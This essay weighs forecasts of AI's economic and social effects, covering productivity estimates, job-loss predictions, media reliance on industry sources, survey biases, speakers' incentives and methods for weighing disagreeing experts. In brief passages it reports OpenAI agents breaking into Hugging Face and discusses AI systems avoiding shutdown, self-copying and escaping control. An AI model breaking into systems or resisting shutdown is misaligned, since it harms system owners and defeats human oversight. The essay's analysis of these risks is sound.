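Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI will take on by the average cost saving on that work. He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and assumed that it would be worth using for about 23% of those within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving on those tasks at about 15%, which gives a gain in total factor productivity of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

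The formula is sound for small changes, so the inputs matter most. The 20% came from a study of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with suitable software around it. Later systems can work on their own for hours, so that input is out of date, and Acemoglu's result applies more to the AI of 2023 than to the AI of 2030. METR's first trial suggests that the cost savings, by contrast, may be too high, because they came from experiments on set tasks like the ones that misled the experts. Aghion and Bunel used more generous inputs and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. The formula also leaves out new inventions, which people who expect explosive growth think will produce most of the gain.

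We can't yet tell from American productivity who is right. It grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025, and total output by about 2.4%. Neither figure is unusual, and Acemoglu, Karger's AI specialists and many insiders would all have expected something like this by now. Even in 2034, when Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends, nobody will be able to detect an extra 0.07 points a year among all the other things that move productivity. A gain of a full point a year would be hard to miss, since the computer boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.65.

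### Jobs

Insiders have been more specific about jobs. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median economist in Karger's survey expects 5% unemployment in 2030, and 6% if AI progress is rapid. These forecasts are far enough apart that the official figures for 2030 should show which was closer, although Amodei said only that unemployment "could" rise that high.

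The official unemployment rate may be the wrong measure, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Karger and colleagues also asked about the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62% in February 2026. Economists expect it to fall by 2050 to 59.2% if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing, and to 55.0% if progress is rapid. With about 270 million American adults, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people. So most of these economists do expect rapid AI progress to eliminate a great many jobs, but over 25 years.

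The early evidence is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others, while older workers were barely affected. In an August 2026 update they put the gap at 19%, but found no widespread job losses. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may have caused at least part of it. Another study found that the overall mix of American occupations had hardly changed.

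This looks more like the start of what Amodei forecast than Hinton's critics might have expected, since Amodei said AI would affect young office workers first. But a 19% gap in the most exposed jobs is much smaller than half of all entry-level office jobs, and it had not raised unemployment to near 10%, though his forecast runs until 2030.

Many of the forecasts in Karger's survey will never be scored, because only one of the three scenarios can happen. If AI progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will learn whether 3.5% or 10% was the better forecast of growth after rapid progress, and economists and insiders will both be able to keep believing their own forecasts.

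## Who gets a hearing, and do interests distort what they say?

Governments and newspapers have to decide whose forecasts of AI's effects to listen to before they can find out which were closest. They mostly listen to people who build AI and to a few famous scientists. Most of these people stand to gain or lose from what the public believes about AI, as do many of their critics.

### Whom journalists quote

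*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. About 33% of the sources came from industry and 17% from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products and announcements, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

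Many of the academics in the news also had ties to companies. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, counted how often large news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news.

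Industry ties may not have caused all of this attention, because companies also hire academics who are already famous. But journalists told Brennen and colleagues that they were short of time and so went back to people who had given them good quotes before. Some also reused quotes from press releases or other newspapers, so one appearance could lead to several more.

A newer study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that 67% of the people quoted in the *New York Times* articles it examined from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. This doesn't show that industry's share has doubled since 2018, because the two studies covered different newspapers in different countries. Some of the quotes may also have come from companies answering questions about their own products, which doesn't make them authorities on the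 future. But Barakat also found that the newspaper tended to use people from industry as its experts on what the technology could do, and to present people from outside as sceptics or contrarians.

Chief executives get much of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by CARMA, which sells media monitoring, found that Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025 and Musk 27%. Amodei, who has made some of the most specific forecasts about jobs and growth, received 4%.

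A review of 30 studies, cited in Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that coverage was mostly positive and had an economic focus. People in the industry often complain that coverage is too negative, and Nielsen accepts that some journalists prefer stories about killer robots and extinction. Most of the studies reviewed predate ChatGPT, so they offer little evidence of how newspapers have covered the warnings of the last few years.

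### The United Nations and Congress

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that alarm about AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it" and the world had to take their warnings seriously, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. In July, the Daily Tribune (2023) reported, he told the Security Council that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of catastrophic risks.

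Guterres treated skill at designing AI as a reason to believe the designers about what it would do to humanity. That is the inference the steam-engine argument is meant to refute. But he did not defer to them completely, since he said it was unclear what some of them meant when they asked for regulation, and he planned to appoint his own scientific advisers.

Legislators and diplomats still consulted the same kinds of people three years later. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Bernie Sanders had invited Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to speak in September. Cotra had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the briefing, Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according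 to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

A week later Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council, along with Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue and Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton helped to invent modern AI. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all humanity, and Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

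None of these seven speakers is an economist or a historian, although much of what they discussed was AI's effect on society. Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how badly a great AI researcher can misjudge such effects. But most of the warnings were about AI systems escaping human control or helping people make weapons, and AI researchers know more about those dangers than about hospital staffing.

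Hinton also said that many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a few years. That may be true, but a senator could easily take it for the typical view. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. Many of them may have changed their minds since, but a survey at least includes researchers who disagree with Hinton.

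The public can't check exactly what Hinton told the politicians. The meeting was a briefing, not a formal hearing, so nobody testified under oath or kept a transcript, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). Sanders invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026).

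Speakers who get a hearing don't always get what they ask for. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that after the companies asked the Security Council for international safety standards, the American delegate opposed a global regulator and urged governments to develop their own expertise.

### Do surveys make speculation look scientific?

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that a politician who consults a survey of experts instead of a few famous people can still be misled. They trace many of today's large forecasts to Singularitarianism, a movement that expected technology to improve faster and faster until machine intelligence transformed humanity. Its best-known writer, Ray Kurzweil, predicted that this would happen in the mid-2040s.

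In *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book about the dangers of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning. He relied instead on surveys of experts, and concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini think many of the experts had themselves absorbed Singularitarian ideas. If so, the surveys gave Kurzweil's speculation "an air of scientific credibility" without adding any evidence for it.

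They are right that the sample was a problem. Bostrom ran the main survey with another philosopher, Vincent Müller, in 2012 and 2013. Only 31% of the people they contacted replied, and about 68% of those who did had attended conferences organised by the two men's own circles. One of these conferences was about building AGI, and few people who thought AGI was impossible would attend it.

Müller and Bostrom published separate results for each group, so we can see how much the choice of sample mattered. The median date for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs was 2040 among people from the AGI conference and 2050 among the hundred most cited AI researchers. The overall date was also 2040, so the unusual sample may have moved it by about ten years. Bostrom could have reached his conclusion about the middle of the century from the second group alone. But only 29 of the hundred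 replied, and they may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

Kurzweil's influence on AI researchers in general is less clear. Fisher and Severini themselves quote Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, who wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were "deeply skeptical" of views like Kurzweil's. His influence also doesn't easily explain why the forecast date in the AI Impacts surveys, which covered a much wider group, moved nearly twenty years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Kurzweil's arguments hardly changed in those years, but AI improved enormously, which is a simpler explanation.

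Fisher and Severini also argue that the dispute is really about how technology develops over history, and that evidence may never fully settle it. Kurzweil expects progress to keep accelerating. The physicist Theodore Modis, one of his main critics, expects it to follow an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. An accelerating curve and an S-curve look much the same at first, so both men can fit theirs to the same data.

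But people can still test what follows from each view. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. He had called the figure only a rough illustration, so this doesn't refute his theory, but it shows that such theories can produce wrong forecasts. Fisher and Severini also take a testable sceptical argument from Acemoglu, who wrote that AI which learns from people won't outperform them. If OpenAI's recent mathematical proofs are correct, he was wrong about at least one field.

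Their criticism of Bostrom is still useful, because a survey records what a group of people believe, and a median date can look like a measurement even when most of the answers are guesses. But calling those guesses Singularitarian doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Who becomes an AI researcher, and who replies

People who expect a lot from AI have more reason to work on it, which may be why the AGI researchers in Armstrong's table gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Selection could also explain part of the move towards earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. If many optimistic people joined the field between 2016 and 2024, the median would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. A standing panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can separate the effect of new entrants from changes of opinion.

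Selection can also happen when researchers decide whether to answer a survey. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, and those who expect human-level AI soon find the survey more interesting:

| When they expect it | Researchers | Share who reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 2040–2070 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| After 2070 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

The median researcher is number 500, counting from the earliest date, and is two thirds of the way through the middle group. If the dates in each group are evenly spread, the true median is 2060. But the survey gets only 110 replies, and more than half come from the first group, so the survey's median will be just before 2040, about twenty years too early, even though everyone answered honestly.

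If the reply rates were reversed, with 5% of the first group and 20% of the last group answering, the median would be after 2070. This could happen if the people who expect AGI soonest are too busy building it to fill in surveys. Leading companies were probably under-represented in the latest AI Impacts survey, so we can't assume its date is too early.

Survey organisers can reduce the bias that arises when people with strong views are more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues tried to do this in their 2023 survey by offering payment and revealing little about the questions in the invitation.

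Too few company researchers answer the large surveys to show whether they expect faster progress than academics do. The two groups do seem to differ in how much they trust companies. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about a thousand American AI experts, about 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people too trusting, or it may show them safeguards that outsiders don't see. People who distrust companies may also prefer to stay at universities.

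Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with arguments about AI safety. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off.

This might mean that experts become worried once they understand the arguments, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who know many astrological terms are probably more likely to believe in astrology. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to explain the arguments to experts who don't know them and see whether their views change.

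### What each side has to gain

Company leaders can make a lot of money if investors believe their forecasts. Suppose an AI company will be worth $20 billion if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and $2 trillion if it transforms the economy. Investors who see a 1% chance of transformation should value the company at about $40 billion. If its chief executive persuades them that the chance is 10%, they should value it at about $218 billion, even though the product hasn't changed.

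Predicting large effects also brings influence, since presidents and diplomats have more reason to meet someone who says they are about to change the world. Such predictions can help bring about what they describe. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio told the Security Council that companies' claims of being trapped in a race should not be accepted, because the race was "the product of choices".

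Critics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Someone well known for doubting AI can sell books and newsletters to readers who share those doubts, and would be embarrassed to change sides. If journalists mostly call outsiders when they want a sceptic, as Barakat's findings suggest, an academic who gives a mixed answer may not get another call. Modis has said he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone else, so he would have a lot to lose if progress didn't follow one.

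Even a proposal to listen to different experts can serve the interests of the people making it. Fisher and Severini, who both work in a university department of government, want political theorists and philosophers of history to have a larger part in debates about AI. Their proposal may still be good, since the Security Council heard from three company heads and could have benefited from hearing a historian.

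### Statements against interest

People rarely say things that will cost them money unless they believe them. Courts use this idea when they decide whether to accept a statement from someone who can't appear as a witness. The likelihood ratio shows why it makes sense:

likelihood ratio = P(says it, if they believe it) / P(says it, if they don't)

Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of praising the company's prospects if the praise is sincere and an 80% chance if it isn't. Praise is only about 1.2 times as likely in the first case, so a listener who began with a 50% belief in the executive's sincerity should move to about 54%. Now suppose an employee has a 5% chance of giving up a fortune to warn people about a danger if they believe in it, and a 0.5% chance if they don't. The warning is 10 times as likely if the employee believes it, so the listener should move from 50% to about 91%.

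Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees who refused to sign keep their shares, but he didn't know that when he refused. Hinton left a senior job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, though this was probably a smaller sacrifice for a successful man in his seventies.

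Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. They also aren't evidence of what most employees think, because newspapers cover people who resign in protest, not colleagues who see no great danger and stay.

It is harder to tell whether a company's warnings go against its interests. According to Yeni Şafak, Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. This seems to go against Anthropic's interests, because a slower company could lose customers to its rivals.

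But warning that its product is dangerous may also be good publicity for an AI company. A product that could threaten humanity sounds powerful, and a company that worries about it sounds responsible. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suggested in 2023 that some chief executives wanted regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen has an interest too, since his firm invests in such competitors.

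Amodei's pledge is fairly weak evidence either way. Anthropic decides for itself how much slowing down is necessary, and it gives up nothing until the pledge delays a product. He also asked for common global standards, which would slow his rivals too. Holding back a finished product that customers want to buy would be much stronger evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

Publicity is not a complete explanation, though. Warnings about superintelligence can lead politicians to restrict the companies trying to build it, and few companies would risk a ban on their product to get publicity. Around the time of the September briefing, SBS News reports, Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and put strict limits on AI development.

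### A biased speaker can be right

If a chief executive would forecast enormous growth whether or not it was coming, we learn nothing from the forecast. The ratio is then 1, and we should believe whatever we believed before. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of such growth should stay at 10%, not drop to 2%. Many people who call a forecast "hype" make this mistake, treating a reason to ignore the speaker as evidence that the forecast is wrong.

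By Todd's count, company leaders' forecasts of AI's capabilities were slightly too optimistic but still more accurate than those of most people with less to gain. A listener who had assumed the opposite of whatever the leaders said would have been very wrong.

The same applies to critics. Barakat works for a firm that campaigns about the politics of technology, so we might suspect her of overstating the industry's influence. We can't judge the 67% figure from her suspected motives, but another researcher could check it by counting the quotes in the same newspaper over the same three months.

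A biased person's statement can sometimes be evidence against their own side. If Amodei cut his forecast for economic growth from 10–15% a year to 4%, that would be striking evidence for slower growth, because he has many reasons to prefer the higher figure.

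## How should a non-expert weigh experts who disagree?

Even after allowing for each speaker's interests, a listener still has to choose between people who know far more about the subject. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a juror or a patient could have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that such trust must be blind. Goldman was a little more hopeful, and thought a non-expert could look at the rivals' arguments, qualifications, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each of them.

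### Goldman's five tests

We can try these tests on the dispute over whether AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, as Amodei said, or only to about 4–5%, which Moll and Imas thought more reasonable.

A non-expert can check some of the arguments. Anyone can look up whether a rich country has ever kept growing by more than 10% a year, but few people can judge how much AI could speed up research. For claims that only experts can check, Goldman suggests watching how the experts answer each other. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who often leaves them unanswered, although a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. This test doesn't help much in the dispute over growth, because each side has an answer to the other's points about how long new technology takes to spread.

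In the survey by Karger and colleagues, most economists and most AI specialists expected less than 10% even after rapid AI progress, which supports Moll and Imas.

Moll and Imas are also better qualified than Amodei, since they study the economy for a living. But Goldman treats a qualification as another form of agreement among experts. A university appoints someone professor of economics when established economists agree that the person has mastered their methods and knows what they consider the basic facts. If the whole profession shares a mistake, a non-expert can't detect it by checking qualifications. Ricardo was one of the most respected economists of his time when he predicted an end to growth.

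Goldman illustrates how much interests can matter with a review of studies of new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations paid for the studies, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when drug companies paid. Companies may mostly pay to study drugs that already look promising, which could explain part of the gap. Amodei has much more money at stake than Moll and Imas do, so this test favours them too, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

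Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A non-expert can therefore tell that an astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly has expertise. Nobody has a record like that for predicting growth above 10%, and Amodei's forecast about computer code is a poor substitute.

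Three of the five tests favour Moll and Imas, but they are not three separate reasons. The numbers and the qualifications both come largely from the economics profession, so the three tests may be closer to one reason. A reader could reasonably lean towards 4–5% without ruling out 10%. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that people can reliably solve such problems by assessing the experts instead of the issue. That doubt seems fair for the dispute over growth, but too pessimistic for an astronomer who has correctly predicted many eclipses.

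### When ten experts count as one

Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report something if it is true as if it is false. If we start with even odds, one such witness's report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If ten witnesses each saw the event separately and all agree, we multiply their ratios and get 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. But if nine of them are only repeating what the tenth told them, the odds are still 3 to 1.

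Goldman showed this with a formula for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim:

combined ratio = [P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, and Y adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. But if Y checks X's reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 45% of the time when X is wrong, the last fraction is 2. If X's ratio is 3, X and Y together then give 6 to 1.

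A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Three independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, together give 27 to 1 for their side. If thirty experts on the other side all repeat one person with the same ratio, together they give only 3 to 1 for theirs. The combined evidence favours the smaller group by 9 to 1.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agreed that counting experts is often a bad idea, but held that an opinion copied from someone else can sometimes add support. He thought Goldman's formal argument depended on an illegitimate assumption. One example in Coady's favor is a town where most of the doctors choose the same surgeon for their own operations. They may follow her advice without question, but their choice of her is good evidence that her advice is sound. Goldman could reply that his formula already allows for this, since doctors who choose carefully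 are more likely to follow a surgeon who is right. A non-expert still has to ask whether the followers would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false.

Coady also used economists' work on information cascades to explain what he thought was right in Goldman's view. Suppose people choose between two restaurants one after another. Each has a private tip that is usually right and can see what earlier people chose. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third may sensibly join them even if her own tip favoured the other one, because two tips probably outweigh one. Everyone after her can reason the same way, so a hundred diners may be relying on two tips. Coady nevertheless gave a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts.

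AI forecasts can cascade too. A researcher with no firm view may choose a date close to the ones famous colleagues have published, and the next survey will count it as another expert opinion. Many forecasters also look at the same METR chart. A survey of 1,580 researchers therefore provides much less evidence than 1,580 independent judgements would, but more than a single judgement, because the respondents work on different problems and clearly don't all copy each other.

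Agreement between experts should count for more when they have different knowledge. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups are less likely to accept a false claim when their members examine it from a wider range of critical viewpoints. If an economist who studied electricity and a researcher who builds AI systems independently expect the same growth, their agreement is more impressive than agreement between two researchers at the same company.

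### Should experts move towards each other?

Philosophers disagree about what experts should do when they learn that someone equally capable disagrees with them. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. He thinks each should become much less confident. Adam Elga similarly thinks people should give the view of someone they consider equally reliable as much weight as their own.

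If you and I seem equally good at arithmetic, Elga has a good argument that I should give your answer as much weight as mine. Suppose I instead assume, whenever we disagree, that you made the mistake. After a hundred disagreements I would conclude that I am much better at arithmetic than you are, which would be absurd because I never checked an answer.

Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 4%. One expert reads it correctly, while another misreads it and says 40%. If both have to move halfway, the expert who was right must give up the correct answer because a colleague made a mistake. In later work Kelly accepted that disagreement is some evidence, but he still thought the original evidence should count as well.

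Kelly is right that splitting the difference can make a good forecast worse. But neither expert can tell from the disagreement alone who misread the evidence, and an expert who misread it will usually feel as sure as one who didn't. His advice is also little help to non-experts, who often have no interpretation of their own to stick to.

Elga's advice doesn't require much compromise in the largest disputes. He points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side has to consider the other equally likely to be right. An AI researcher who expects rapid growth and an economist who doesn't may be in a similar position, since they also disagree about how useful economic history is.

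If experts did all compromise, counting them afterwards could easily mislead a non-expert. Ten people who settled on 20% after discussing a question may seem to have made ten separate judgements. It would be better to ask for their forecasts both before and after they talk to each other.

### A two-month debate about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people's views converge when they have time to understand the arguments. In spring 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The concerned group had 11 experts, and the sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The groups spent eight weeks reading, discussing the question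 online and talking in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The groups hardly converged:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

Some of this small movement came from events outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and the news may have changed more minds than the other group's arguments did.

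The sceptics in this study expected AI to keep advancing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. So the groups mostly disagreed about how soon such outcomes would come and how well people would prevent them.

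They also started from different assumptions. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Both reference classes were among those Alexander's readers argued about, and after two months of discussion the participants still hadn't settled which was better.

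The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

A crux can matter a lot to one person even if resolving it is expected to do little to reduce the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and would lower that estimate to 6.2% if a certain event happened. But this person gives the event only a 20% chance, and would raise the estimate to 29.7% if it didn't happen. The most likely result is therefore a small move away from agreement.

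*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they start with the same probabilities and each knows what the other now believes. The proof doesn't apply to the two groups' stubborn disagreement, because they plainly did not start with the same probabilities and nobody is perfectly rational.

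In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics heard the concerned group's argument at length and remained unconvinced. One reader thought this was strong evidence against the argument because the sceptics were good forecasters, but superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on tests, which makes this less persuasive. Another reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the other side left out its first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The researchers thought the groups understood each other well, but this is an important point to miss.

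The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so we can't conclude that experts in general never change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Disagreement just before a breakthrough

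Disagreement among experts may not mean that a dramatic advance is far off. AI Impacts looked at major inventions such as the laser, penicillin and nuclear weapons, and found that in nearly every case experts disagreed substantially about which methods would work right up until the advance arrived. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain tried to develop it as an injection.

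This makes sense, because nobody can settle such an argument without building the thing or running the experiment. But it doesn't mean that disagreement predicts a breakthrough. AI Impacts looked at inventions that succeeded and did not check the pattern systematically. To know whether disagreement predicts anything, we would also have to count the cases where experts argued for decades and nothing worked.

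### What financial markets can tell us

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might be a better guide than experts. Interest rates seem especially useful, because beliefs about future growth affect how much people want to save. Economists often describe the long-run rate, after inflation, with this formula:

*r* = *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the interest rate, *g* is the growth rate people expect, *δ* measures their impatience, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If *δ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 12.5% gives a rate of 13.5%, because people have less reason to save and more reason to borrow when they expect to be much richer soon.

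In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates were much too low for investors to be expecting either explosive growth or human extinction from AI in the near future. People who expect either have little reason to save, which would push rates up.

Low interest rates are evidence against the boldest forecasts, but we shouldn't give them too much weight. Government borrowing and many other things also move interest rates. An investor who correctly expects rates to rise may lose money for years while waiting for others to agree, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. We also can't tell from low rates whether investors have studied the evidence on AI and rejected it or have hardly thought about it.

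Share prices are even harder to interpret as forecasts of growth. An AI company could become enormously valuable by replacing workers and collecting part of their former wages, even if the economy grew at an ordinary rate.

Prediction markets let people bet on events directly, but they also work poorly for distant ones. Suppose a contract bought in 2026 pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050 and costs 40 cents. Someone who instead invested the 40 cents at 4% a year would have about $1.03 by 2050. So even someone certain that AGI would arrive by 2050 would do slightly better by not buying the contract, unless the market paid interest. The price could therefore stay at 40 cents even if every trader believed the probability was much higher.

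### AI systems as forecasters

On questions that resolve sooner, market prices are very hard to beat. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the current price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analysed results for 527 forecasters and found that none had reliably beaten the price after he corrected for the number of comparisons. A program that copied the price would therefore have been among the best.

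The claim that AI systems now match superforecasters rests on the same test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July. This means the results were too uncertain to show a difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, generates smaller questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

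The comparison is also indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment criticises this fixed baseline in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and says that many questions favour machines because they involve a lot of data. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

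Contests between human forecasters and AI systems have had mixed results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly contests on Metaculus up to mid-2025. Professional forecasters outscored AI systems in all four, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance. The systems have improved since then. In August 2026, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company reported in Telling the Future (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that was still under way. He had changed his mind since arguing a year earlier that AI systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he described the standings as "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests.

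These systems are cheap and fast enough for an ordinary person to use. They can read foreign election reports or look up how often similar events have happened, which might take a person days. But researchers have tested them on questions quite different from the ones that divide insiders and sceptics.

Many of those questions are conditional, such as how many jobs would disappear if AI progress were rapid. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may be better, but the experts he spoke to thought they still trailed the best superforecasters.

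Even a good conditional forecast may not show a government what to do. For example, a serious AI accident may be more likely in 2028 if a country passes a strict AI law in 2027, because countries are more likely to pass such laws when they can already see danger. This wouldn't mean that the law causes accidents. To test whether AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation, the institute is using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

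Long-run forecasts are hard to check because the results can take fifty years to arrive. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also been poor at predicting AI progress. Earlier in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the best of both gave only about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Telling a system to assume that AI will improve quickly doesn't seem to fix this. The experts told Alexander that the system just raises all its estimates without working out what faster progress would mean.

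Several AI systems that agree may also amount to only one or two independent sources. They learn from much of the same text and search the same web pages, so if five of them give the same date for AGI, they may all be repeating one survey.

### How to combine two probabilities

A non-expert who can't choose between two experts can pool their forecasts. Suppose an insider gives some harmful effect of AI a 40% chance and a sceptic gives it 4%. The simplest method is to take the average:

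(40% + 4%) / 2 = 22%

Another method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The insider's odds are 0.40/0.60, or 2/3, and the sceptic's are 0.04/0.96, or 1/24. We multiply the two and take the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

√(2/3 × 1/24) = √(1/36) = 1/6

Odds of 1/6 are a probability of 1/7, or 14.3%.

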